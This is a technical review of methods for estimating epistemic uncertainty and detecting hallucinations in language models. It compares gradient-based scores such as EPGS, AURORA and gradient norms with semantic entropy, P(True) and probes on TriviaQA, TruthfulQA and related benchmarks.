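Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, focus on false answers that a model gives confidently and consistently. They hypothesise that these answers are memorised errors that sit in sharp minima of the loss −ln p, where small changes to the trained parameters raise the loss steeply. Facts learned from many contexts should instead sit in flat minima, where the same changes barely affect the loss. Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), is designed to detect sharp minima without computing the curvature.

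After the model answers, a separate program picks out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". The user computes the gradient of the loss on that name with respect to the parameters of the last transformer block. The user then adds random noise to the question's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, and computes the gradient again. The score is

S = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy)).

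The supporting theorem does not justify the score S, because it bounds the size of the noisy gradient, while S uses only that gradient's direction. At an exact minimum, the bound is the largest curvature times the size of a parameter change that would have the same effect as the noise. If g_clean is (1, 0) and g_noisy is (10, 0), the gradient has grown tenfold but S is still zero. S is also zero at any exact minimum, however sharp, because g_clean is zero there.

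Liew and colleagues tested the hypothesis by computing the largest curvature for 50 correct and 50 false answers by Llama-3-8B to TriviaQA questions, each with a probability above 80%. On average, the curvature was 2.5 times as large for the false answers, and its Spearman correlation with EPGS was 0.862. This fits the hypothesis, but a small difference in confidence could also explain it. In logistic regression, the curvature of −ln p is p(1 − p)‖x‖², so for the same ‖x‖, an answer with a probability of 0.95 has 2.4 times the curvature of one with 0.98.

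Even if the hypothesis is right, sharpness differs from posterior variance. In the Laplace approximation, high curvature of the training loss *lowers* epistemic uncertainty. EPGS concerns the curvature of the loss on an answer the model has just produced, which reflects how sensitive the answer is to the parameters but not how far the training data allow the parameters to vary.

The geometric explanation is harder to accept because the theory assumes small changes and the noise is large. At the default setting, the noise was about 8 times as long as the embeddings for Llama-2-7B and 47 times as long for Mistral-7B. Liew and colleagues conclude that sharpness must be a large-scale feature of the loss. A simpler possibility is that the noise makes the question unrecognisable. If the cosine then has about the same value for every question, the score ranks answers only by ‖g_clean‖. Replacing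 the noise with an irrelevant sentence, "I just drank a coffee," gave an AUROC of 0.809 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.813 for EPGS. Testing ‖g_clean‖ alone would show how much the perturbation adds.

Their detection results can be valid even if the explanation is wrong. To isolate confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions with consistent answers. The table compares EPGS on these questions with the best of six other scores, including semantic entropy, effective rank and a version of P(True). SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches.

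| Dataset | Llama-2-7B: EPGS | Llama-2-7B: best other score | Llama-3-8B: EPGS | Llama-3-8B: best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS had the highest AUROC throughout, but its lead was large only on SQuAD. Semantic entropy came second on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, so the filter evidently left some variation among the samples. On TruthfulQA, without the filter, EPGS scored 0.658 to 0.699 across three models, while semantic entropy scored only 0.416 to 0.549. For two of the three models, the best of the other methods came within about 0.01 of EPGS.

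None of these scores is trained on correctness labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But EPGS's advantage depends on how the answers are marked. It was best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when Liew and colleagues marked answers by their similarity in meaning to the reference, but in 6 when they marked them by shared words. They say that its AUROC changes by less than 2% across noise levels, although on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B it ranged from 0.692 to 0.798.

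In one of their experiments, taking the gradients from the output layer instead of the last transformer block lowered the AUROC from 0.69–0.97 to 0.46–0.76. So, at least for this score, extending the backward pass beyond the output layer to earlier parameters adds information about errors.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare but true facts, because models often memorise these too. Such a flag is a false alarm when the goal is to detect errors, but it could be correct as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since plausible parameter settings may well give different predictions about a fact that appears in only a few documents.

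### Detectors trained on gradients

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise the gradients that accompany errors. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* with their EGH method. They assume that a hallucinated answer depends less on the question than a correct one does. To measure this, they run a language model on the answer twice, with and without the question, and add up the KL divergences between its token predictions in the two runs.

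Hu and colleagues choose two features using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and derivatives at one point. The features are the difference between the answer's final hidden states in the two runs and a gradient of the divergence with respect to these states. The expansion starts from the run without the question, where the divergence is zero because the model is compared with itself. Zero is the lowest value the divergence can take, so the gradient there is also zero, and the first-order term meant to justify the features vanishes. In practice, they compute the divergence between the two different runs and backpropagate it, which gives a usable feature. They then train a small neural network on a weighted sum of the two features.

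EGH does not measure the epistemic uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. Hu and colleagues tested it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-3, but computed the features with other models, such as Llama-2-7B. Its assumption about how answers depend on the question also fails for common misconceptions, since a popular false answer can depend on the question as strongly as a true one.

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) follows the question with a fixed word, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", instead of the model's answer, and computes the gradient of the loss on that word for one weight matrix in each layer. From labelled examples, it calculates the average gradient for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. For a new question, it computes the cosine similarities between the question's gradient and these averages at every layer, and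 a small transformer learns to predict the outcome from them.

Because the gradient depends only on the question and the fixed word, two conflicting answers to the same question get the same score. Cosine similarity also discards the gradient's length, which is all that the squared gradient norm measures. The score therefore predicts only whether the model tends to get such questions right. Grad Detect was most accurate at recognising questions that the model would decline to answer, at 94% to 99%. This is less surprising given that many refusals begin with a word like "Unfortunately".

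AURORA does use the answer. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *AURORA*, attach a LoRA adapter to the model and compute the gradient of the loss on a question and answer. From this they derive δW, the direction in which training on the answer would change the weight matrix W, and calculate the matrix after one hypothetical step of size γ:

G = W − γδW.

The model never takes this step. If the adapter's matrix B is still at its initial value of zero, δW contains only the part of the full weight gradient that lies along the 16 random rows of matrix A.

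One group of features describes the angles between W and G. AURORA computes the cosine similarity between each row of W and the corresponding row of G, then the skewness of these values, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. It does the same for the columns. If four rows have cosines of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the skewness is −1.15, because one row has a much larger angle, and so a lower cosine, than the others. Zhang and colleagues wrongly associate this pattern with positive skewness. This affects their interpretation but not the detector, which learns from labelled examples how to use each value.

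The other feature is the rotation ratio. A singular value decomposition writes W as USVᵀ, where U and V contain its main output and input directions and S is a diagonal matrix of strengths. Expressing G in the same directions gives UᵀGV. If the step only changes the strengths, this matrix is still diagonal. Nonzero entries off the diagonal show that the step mixes the directions, and the rotation ratio is the Frobenius norm of those entries divided by that of the whole matrix. For example, if W is diag(2, 1) and the step adds 0.1 to one off-diagonal entry, the ratio is 0.1/2.24, or about 0.045. If the step instead changes W to diag(2.1, 1), the ratio is zero.

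For small steps, the rotation ratio grows in proportion to the gradient, so it probably depends strongly on how improbable the answer is under the model. In logistic regression, the gradient of −ln p, where p is the probability of the given label, has length (1 − p)‖x‖, which is 19 times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95. If a model gives a probability near 1 to 1932 as the year a bridge opened, training it on the answer 1930 would require a large update, even if all plausible parameter settings agree on 1932. If the model gives a high probability to a false year, training it on that year requires only a small update. AURORA therefore measures how improbable an answer is under the model rather than the epistemic uncertainty about it.

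### Comparing gradients with hidden states under equal supervision

All three trained detectors learn from examples labeled correct or incorrect, so outperforming a score that uses no labels does not show that gradients helped. On TriviaQA, Grad Detect's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's on all eleven models, but only Grad Detect was trained on labeled examples. The table compares each detector with one trained on hidden states. HARP, the detector compared with AURORA, projects hidden states onto selected directions before classifying them.

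| Test | With gradients | Hidden states only |
|---|---|---|
| EGH, ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| Grad Detect, TriviaQA, AUROC | 0.81–0.86 | 0.69–0.77 |
| AURORA, trained and tested on the same dataset, balanced accuracy | 0.940–0.969 | 0.953–0.970 |
| AURORA, one training dataset and four test datasets, balanced accuracy | 0.776–0.902 | 0.670–0.901 |

The EGH comparison is the best controlled, because Hu and colleagues changed only the features and kept the classifier and labels the same. Adding the gradient to the hidden states raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while the gradient alone reached only 74.2%. EGH also beat SAPLMA, a separate hidden-state probe, by 1.4 to 3.8 points on four tasks from HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers. But its best accuracy on the general questions task was 83.0%, which is lower than the 83.7% a detector would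 get by never reporting a hallucination, since only 815 of the 5,000 answers in that set are hallucinated.

Grad Detect beat its hidden-state probe by a much larger margin, but the probe was a weak baseline. It used only the last layer, while Grad Detect combined information from all layers. On all eleven models, the probe had a lower AUROC than the model's ordinary confidence score, which needs no training. A fairer test would measure how close the hidden states at every layer are to the averages for correct and incorrect answers, and give these similarities to the same small transformer.

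In Kamat and colleagues' experiments, detectors that used only the final five layers kept 98–99% of the full detector's accuracy, and those that used only the first five kept 96–97%. Most of the useful gradient signal must therefore be available in either group of layers, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that over 97% of it is concentrated in the final five. The percentages also make both groups look more informative than they are, because guessing would already give 50% accuracy on the balanced data, about two-thirds of the full detector's.

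AURORA did slightly worse on average than HARP, a stronger rival, for all four models when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. It did better when the datasets differed. Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on one of HaluEval, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD and averaged its balanced accuracy over all four. AURORA had the higher average in 14 of 16 comparisons, and it still leads by about 0.80 to 0.76 when the training dataset is excluded. The comparison may understate its lead, because Zhang and colleagues generally used the best cutoff for the rival methods but fixed AURORA's at 0.5.

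This is good evidence that AURORA's features transfer better than HARP's, but it doesn't show that the gradients are responsible. The size of AURORA's classifier, which has 16 layers of 4,096 units, or roughly 250 million weights, could also contribute to the result. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the answer's token probabilities, which would show whether AURORA detects more than low-probability tokens.

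The detectors also transferred unevenly across datasets. With Llama-3-8B, AURORA trained on HotpotQA had a balanced accuracy of 0.967 on TriviaQA but only 0.563 on HaluEval, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. HARP had a similar gap, at 0.972 and 0.647. Both detectors probably learned features that the false answers in HotpotQA and TriviaQA happen to share, so success on one after training on the other is weak evidence of how well they would recognise errors from a new source.

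## How far the estimates agree on factual benchmarks

Two uncertainty scores can agree in different ways. They may rank questions similarly, which Spearman correlation measures. They may predict errors equally well, as measured by AUROC. Or they may flag the same answers as most doubtful, which matters to someone who has time to check only those.

Suppose a model answers six questions and gets the first two wrong. Scores A and B rank its answers from 1 (least uncertain) to 6 (most uncertain).

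| Question | Model's answer | Rank under A | Rank under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | Wrong | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Correct | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Correct | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Correct | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | Correct | 1 | 4 |

Each score gives the wrong answer higher uncertainty in six of the eight wrong-correct pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But A is highest for the answers to questions 1 and 3, while B is highest for the answers to questions 2 and 5. Checking the two most uncertain answers would therefore reveal a different error with each score. The Spearman correlation between the scores is −0.54.

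Scores that disagree in this way are worth combining. Averaging the two ranks puts both wrong answers above all the correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 1. Highly correlated scores can also differ in AUROC. Swapping questions 2 and 4 in A's ranking gives a ranking that has a correlation of 0.94 with the original but an AUROC of 0.875.

### Gradient norms on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

Grünefeld and colleagues compared the squared gradient norm with semantic entropy and P(True) on both datasets, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. To save computation, they stored the parameters of the last three models at 4-bit precision and used a ready-made compressed version of Llama 2. Another language model graded each answer by checking whether it meant the same as a reference answer.

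For each score, they trained a logistic regression to predict correctness and averaged its AUROC over 300 resamplings of the data. A logistic regression with one input can only keep the score's ranking or reverse it, so in effect it learns from the labels whether high values indicate errors. If the signal is weak, it may learn the wrong direction. A score with an AUROC of 0.55 would average 0.53 if the regression learned the right direction in four out of five resamplings.

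The table includes results for p(1 − p), which Grünefeld and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty, and for a regression that uses both p(1 − p) and the gradient norm.

| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Squared gradient norm | p(1 − p) | Gradient norm and p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
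| TriviaQA, OLMo 1B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| **TriviaQA, mean** | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, OLMo 1B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
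| **TruthfulQA, mean** | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, P(True) was clearly the best score, and the gradient norm performed close to chance. On TruthfulQA, the gradient norm, semantic entropy and P(True) were equally weak, and combining the gradient norm with p(1 − p) worked best.

Most of the combination's performance comes from p(1 − p), which needs no backward pass and reached an AUROC of 0.60 on its own. On TruthfulQA, adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC by 0.10 for Phi-4 and 0.06 for OLMo but lowered it slightly for both Llama models. The average gain was 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054). On TriviaQA, the average gain was 0.006, and its confidence interval included zero.

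Grünefeld and colleagues also ran paired t-tests over ten random train-test splits, corrected for multiple comparisons. On TruthfulQA, the gradient norm alone did not differ significantly from semantic entropy (p = 0.575) or P(True) (p = 0.985), but the combination beat both (p < 0.001). On TriviaQA, the gradient norm was significantly worse than both, and the combination was better than semantic entropy but worse than P(True).

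These p-values are probably too small, because the ten divisions reuse the same questions and so are not independent. The tests also average over the four models first, so they give little indication of whether a fifth model would behave the same way. In the table, the differences between models are often larger than those between methods.

### Correlation with P(True)

P(True) measures confidence, so a negative correlation with the gradient norm means that the two scores agree.

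| Model | Spearman correlation, TriviaQA | Spearman correlation, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| OLMo 1B | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Phi-4 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| All answers pooled | −0.21 | −0.23 |

All the correlations have the expected sign and are statistically significant, but they are weak, so flagging answers by one score gives a set that overlaps little with the set flagged by the other. Suppose a user flags the 10% of answers with the highest gradient norms and the 10% with the lowest P(True). If the scores were unrelated, 10% of the first group would also be in the second. With correlations of this size, the overlap would be about 14% to 21%, assuming the scores are related like two jointly normal variables.

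Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm and P(True) capture largely different information, but a lot of noise in one or both scores could also explain the data. If noise makes up half the variance of each score, an underlying correlation of −0.4 would appear as −0.2. P(True) depends on which five alternative answers the model happened to produce for its prompt, and the gradient norm depends on the length and wording of the answer. Recomputing both scores with new samples would show how stable they are.

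The TruthfulQA results don't settle this. The gradient norm and P(True) both had an AUROC of 0.55 and were weakly correlated, much as in the six-question example, but two sets of random numbers would also have similar AUROCs and no correlation. A more informative test would be to combine the gradient norm with P(True) and see whether the AUROC rises, as it does in the example when the ranks are averaged. Grünefeld and colleagues combined the gradient norm only with p(1 − p).

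The pooled correlations are harder to interpret than those for single models, because the scale of the gradient norm differs between models. Suppose the two scores are unrelated within each of two models, but the first model's gradient norms are all larger than the second's and its P(True) values are all smaller. With equal numbers of answers from each model, the pooled Spearman correlation is −0.75.

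Something similar seems to have happened on TruthfulQA, where the pooled correlation of −0.23 is stronger than that of any single model. The average over models, weighted by the number of answers, is −0.15. On TriviaQA, the weighted average is −0.21, the same as the pooled correlation. Grünefeld and colleagues estimated from the pooled data that the scores share about 4% of their variance. Squaring the correlations for single models gives between 1% and 7%.

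### Transfer between models

To test whether gradient norms indicate errors in the same way in every model, Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on three models and tested it on the fourth. They also tried dividing each gradient norm by the squared length of the model's parameter vector to make the scales more comparable.

| Dataset and test model | Trained on the same model | Trained on the other three | Trained on the other three, scores divided |
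|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA, OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA, OLMo 1B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Transfer failed, with average AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.48. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the direction of the link between gradient size and correctness varies across models.

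Several pairs of AUROCs sum to 1. On TruthfulQA, for example, Phi-4's AUROC was 0.63 with its own classifier and 0.37 with the transferred one, because the two classifiers ranked its answers in opposite orders. AUROC depends only on the ranking within the test model, so a difference in scale cannot lower it directly. With one input, transfer can fail only by reversing the ranking.

This failure could occur even if the direction is the same in every model, because the training data mix three scales. If the model with the smallest gradients makes the most mistakes, the combined data may associate small gradients with errors, even though large gradients go with errors within each model. The effect of dividing the scores suggests that scale matters in this way. Division cannot change the order of the answers within any model, yet it changed one AUROC from 0.45 to 0.55 and another from 0.53 to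 0.47, so it must have reversed the direction that the regression learned from the other three models.

Phi-4's AUROC on TriviaQA was below chance even though the classifier was trained on Phi-4's own answers. This may be because a logistic regression takes its direction from which group has the higher mean, and a few very large gradient norms can raise the mean of a group whose values are otherwise low. Reversing the direction would give Phi-4 an AUROC of 0.58 and raise the four-model mean on TriviaQA from 0.52 to 0.56, about the same as for semantic entropy.

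That would make the score slightly more useful for detecting errors, but not necessarily a better measure of epistemic uncertainty. A measure of missing knowledge should be higher for wrong answers, so the score is not working as one in any model where wrong answers have lower gradient norms. This could happen if wrong answers are longer, since longer answers tend to have smaller gradient norms. The raw AUROC for each model, with higher scores always treated as a sign of error, would show where it happens.

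Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that p(1 − p) transfers better because it depends only on output probabilities. They cite the combined classifier's AUROC of 0.61 for Phi-4 on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA after training on the other models. The results for Llama 3.2 3B contradict this. The combined classifier's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.33 on TruthfulQA and from 0.67 to 0.35 on TriviaQA when it was trained on the other models instead of on Llama itself. The gradient norm alone was near chance in these tests, so the reversal most likely came from p(1 − p).

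### Does the type of question explain the results?

Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to the kind of question each contains. TriviaQA tests memorised facts, and a model's confidence can be as high for a distorted memory as for an accurate one, so they consider uncertainty and correctness largely independent there. TruthfulQA questions have both a true answer and a popular false one, and plausible parameter settings may differ in which they produce. They add that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than researchers have assumed.

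P(True) predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.69 for the same models, which is evidence against the first part of this explanation. The models' outputs therefore contain information about which factual answers are wrong, and p(1 − p) captures some of it, with an AUROC of 0.60. The gradient norm's poor result reflects a property of that score rather than of factual errors in general.

The second part depends heavily on Phi-4. The gradient norm's mean AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.52 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on TruthfulQA, and all of this rise comes from Phi-4, which went from 0.42 to 0.63. Without Phi-4, the mean falls from 0.55 to 0.52.

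The broader claim about hallucinations also depends on the assumption that the squared gradient norm measures epistemic uncertainty in these models. That assumption is untested for models of this size, and the score shrinks at high confidence, which is a reason to doubt it. A near-chance AUROC could mean that parameter disagreement is unrelated to factual errors, as Grünefeld and colleagues propose, or that the gradient norm estimates that disagreement poorly. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

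Their explanation of the P(True) results is better supported. They argue that P(True) loses its advantage on TruthfulQA because a model that has learned a misconception will also rate it as true. Other researchers have found the same drop with different models.

### Gradient-free scores in other studies

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. All the methods scored the same answers, and those that need samples used the same five per question. Another language model marked the answers, and Li and colleagues left out those in which the tested model said it did not know.

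None of the 16 methods computes a gradient of the language model or uses an ensemble, so Li and colleagues' results can't show how gradient-based and gradient-free scores compare. The methods they class as white-box use hidden states or attention maps. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models for gradient-free scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
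| Semantic entropy | 0.709–0.791 | 0.544–0.602 |
| Self-evaluation, a form of P(True) | 0.762–0.878 | 0.551–0.604 |
| Perplexity, computed from the answer's token probabilities | 0.757–0.910 | 0.558–0.689 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness | 0.827–0.917 | 0.751–0.857 |

All the scores that use no correctness labels did much worse on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figures are imprecise because each test set was a fifth of the data, or at most about 163 questions.

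The label "semantic entropy probe" in this benchmark is misleading. Li and colleagues list the method as trained on semantic entropy, but they describe an implementation that learns from answers marked correct or hallucinated. Its AUROC of 0.695 to 0.900 on TriviaQA is therefore another result for a correctness probe and does not show how well a probe can reproduce semantic entropy.

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did far better here than in the experiment by Grünefeld and colleagues. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, with an AUROC of 0.791 here and 0.51 in their experiment. Kuhn and colleagues had obtained 0.83 on the same dataset with an older model. Semantic entropy can also work well with small models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.769 on one benchmark with the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.540 on another.

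The two studies of Llama 3.2 3B differ in ways that could affect their results. Li and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions, and Grünefeld and colleagues compressed the model's parameters. They may also have used different tests of whether two answers mean the same thing. A poor test alone could produce figures as low as those of Grünefeld and colleagues, judging by how much Hoche and colleagues gained on TriviaQA by replacing this test.

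Errors in marking the answers are a less likely explanation. If they were random, they would shrink every score's AUROC margin over chance (0.5) by the same proportion. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin of P(True) was 0.26 in OpenHalDet and 0.09 in the experiment by Grünefeld and colleagues, about a third as large. The margin of semantic entropy fell much further, from 0.29 to 0.01. This suggests that something affected semantic entropy in particular, but the comparison is rough because the two versions of P(True) also differ.

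It is therefore uncertain whether the gradient norm combined with p(1 − p) beats semantic entropy on TriviaQA. The combination had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy in the same experiment, but semantic entropy usually scores well above 0.61 on this benchmark. Whatever lowered its score in this experiment may also have lowered the gradient norm's, and only a test on the same answers could show by how much.

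The TruthfulQA comparison is more reliable, because other studies also find that semantic entropy is weak on this dataset. Cho and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.58, with an average entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. In OpenHalDet, however, perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, reached up to 0.689. The combined score's 0.63 therefore does not show that gradients are needed to do better than semantic entropy on such questions.

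### Correlations with semantic entropy and probes

The correlation with P(True) does not show how closely gradient-based scores follow semantic entropy or a probe's output. Grünefeld and colleagues do not report either correlation, and OpenHalDet provides neither because it includes no gradient-based method. The studies of Bayesian adapters and draft models also do not compare ensemble scores with semantic entropy on the same factual questions, only with correctness or a reference.

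Gradient-free scores often agree fairly well with one another. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) reports average Pearson correlations generally above 0.5 between scores computed from a language model's outputs. The task was grading students' answers, so the correlations may differ on factual questions. Scores computed from the same samples share sampling noise, which raises their correlation. The gradient norm and P(True) share less input, so their correlation should be lower even if both respond to the same gaps in knowledge.

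*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separately tests how well the spread of an ensemble's predictions, the entropy of a single model and a hidden-state probe predict the part of a model's loss that better training could remove. For the largest Qwen setting, the spread explained 54% of the variance in this loss and single-model entropy explained 10%. If these figures are squared correlations, the correlation between spread and entropy could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the results hardly limit how similar the two rankings are.

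One study does correlate semantic entropy with a quantity computed from gradients, but the gradients serve another purpose. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, examined group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training a language model with rewards. GRPO samples several answers to a question, gives each a reward and adjusts the parameters to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the proposed adjustments differ from one sampled answer to the next:

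V = (1/G) Σ_i ‖A_i g_i − m‖².

G is the number of answers, g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of answer i, and A_i is the reward of answer i minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The vector m is the average of A_i g_i over the G answers.

They correlated V with several measures of how much the answers vary, on two sets of mathematical problems. Cosine dispersion is the average distance between vectors representing the answers' content. Barycentric transport groups the answers by meaning, then measures how far the groups lie from a common centre. The table also gives each measure's correlation with the success rate, the share of sampled answers that were correct.

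| Measure | V, MATH | V, OlympiadBench | Success rate, MATH | Success rate, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.285 | −0.066 | −0.317 | −0.424 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.165 | −0.733 | −0.435 |
| Cosine dispersion | 0.578 | 0.136 | −0.660 | −0.467 |
| Barycentric transport | 0.610 | 0.147 | −0.728 | −0.452 |

Semantic entropy was more strongly related to the success rate than to V on both datasets. The definition of V helps explain this. If a model gives four different wrong answers to a problem, semantic entropy reaches its maximum of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. But all four answers have the same reward, so every A_i is zero, and so is V. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for a weak correlation on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, where many answers differ in meaning but earn similarly low rewards. Groups of uniformly wrong answers are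 probably also common on OlympiadBench's harder mathematical problems.

The correlation of 0.406 is not evidence that semantic entropy approximates a gradient-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Computing V requires the correct answer, because the rewards depend on it. V also measures variation among one model's answers, not among parameter settings. In the mathematical experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared complete solutions rather than final answers, so two solutions that reached the same correct answer by different methods could count as disagreement.

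A version of V without the rewards would be more relevant. The gradients g_i average to zero over all the answers a model could give, weighted by their probabilities, so their variance equals the average of ‖g_i‖², which is closely related to Wang and Ji's expected gradient norm. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns this variance without rewards, but the correlations they report are for the version that includes them.

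## Tests where the true answer distribution is known or approximated

Error detection cannot validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a user asks a model to name one medication for type 2 diabetes, and a perfectly informed model would answer metformin with probability 0.6, sulfonylureas with 0.3 and DPP-4 inhibitors with 0.1. The table compares three models with this reference distribution, p*.

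| Model's probabilities, in the same order | Correct answers | Entropy | KL(p*‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 100% | 0.898 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 100% | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 100% | 0.112 | 0.956 |

All three models always give a correct answer, so a correctness test cannot distinguish them. The first model's answer distribution matches the reference exactly, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero and its high entropy is entirely aleatoric. The second model has the same entropy and the third has much less, yet both diverge from the reference by about 0.9 nats. If the answer key were incomplete and listed only metformin, the test would favor the third model over the first, because it would count 40% of the first model's answers as wrong but only 2% of the third's.

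A better test compares each score with the divergence KL(p*‖p), which Bakman and colleagues also use to define epistemic uncertainty. This test requires a reference distribution for every question, which few datasets have. Researchers have usually chosen questions with a single answer instead. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats aleatoric uncertainty in its datasets as negligible. *MAQA* (2024) provided evidence that this choice matters, using a new dataset that includes questions with several answers. Existing scores had lower AUROCs on world-knowledge questions with several answers than on those with one.

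### Reference distributions from text counts

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) estimates reference distributions for questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, producing the datasets MAQA* and AmbigQA*. It assumes that an ideal model with unlimited training data would give each answer as often as the training text supports it.

They first had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question to ask for exactly one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 fuel and 25 oxygen, so the reference probabilities are about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. They discarded any question with an answer that no passage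 supported, which left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*.

Wikipedia is only a substitute for the models' real training text. Counts from two much larger collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions, with average Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.05 to 0.10. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

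### Scores with one and with several valid answers

For each question, Tomov and colleagues sampled 30 answers, grouped them by meaning and computed KL(p*‖p). They then evaluated each estimator by concordance, the probability that, of two random questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For comparison, they used 2,000 TriviaQA questions, each with one correct answer.

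The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Four of the estimators use the model's output: semantic entropy, iterative prompting, maximum sentence probability (one minus the probability of the most likely answer) and SAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. Tomov and colleagues also trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict the divergence from the hidden state at the end of the question. The ensemble estimate is the mutual information among the three models, which stand in for samples from a posterior.

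| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
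| Mutual information among the models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

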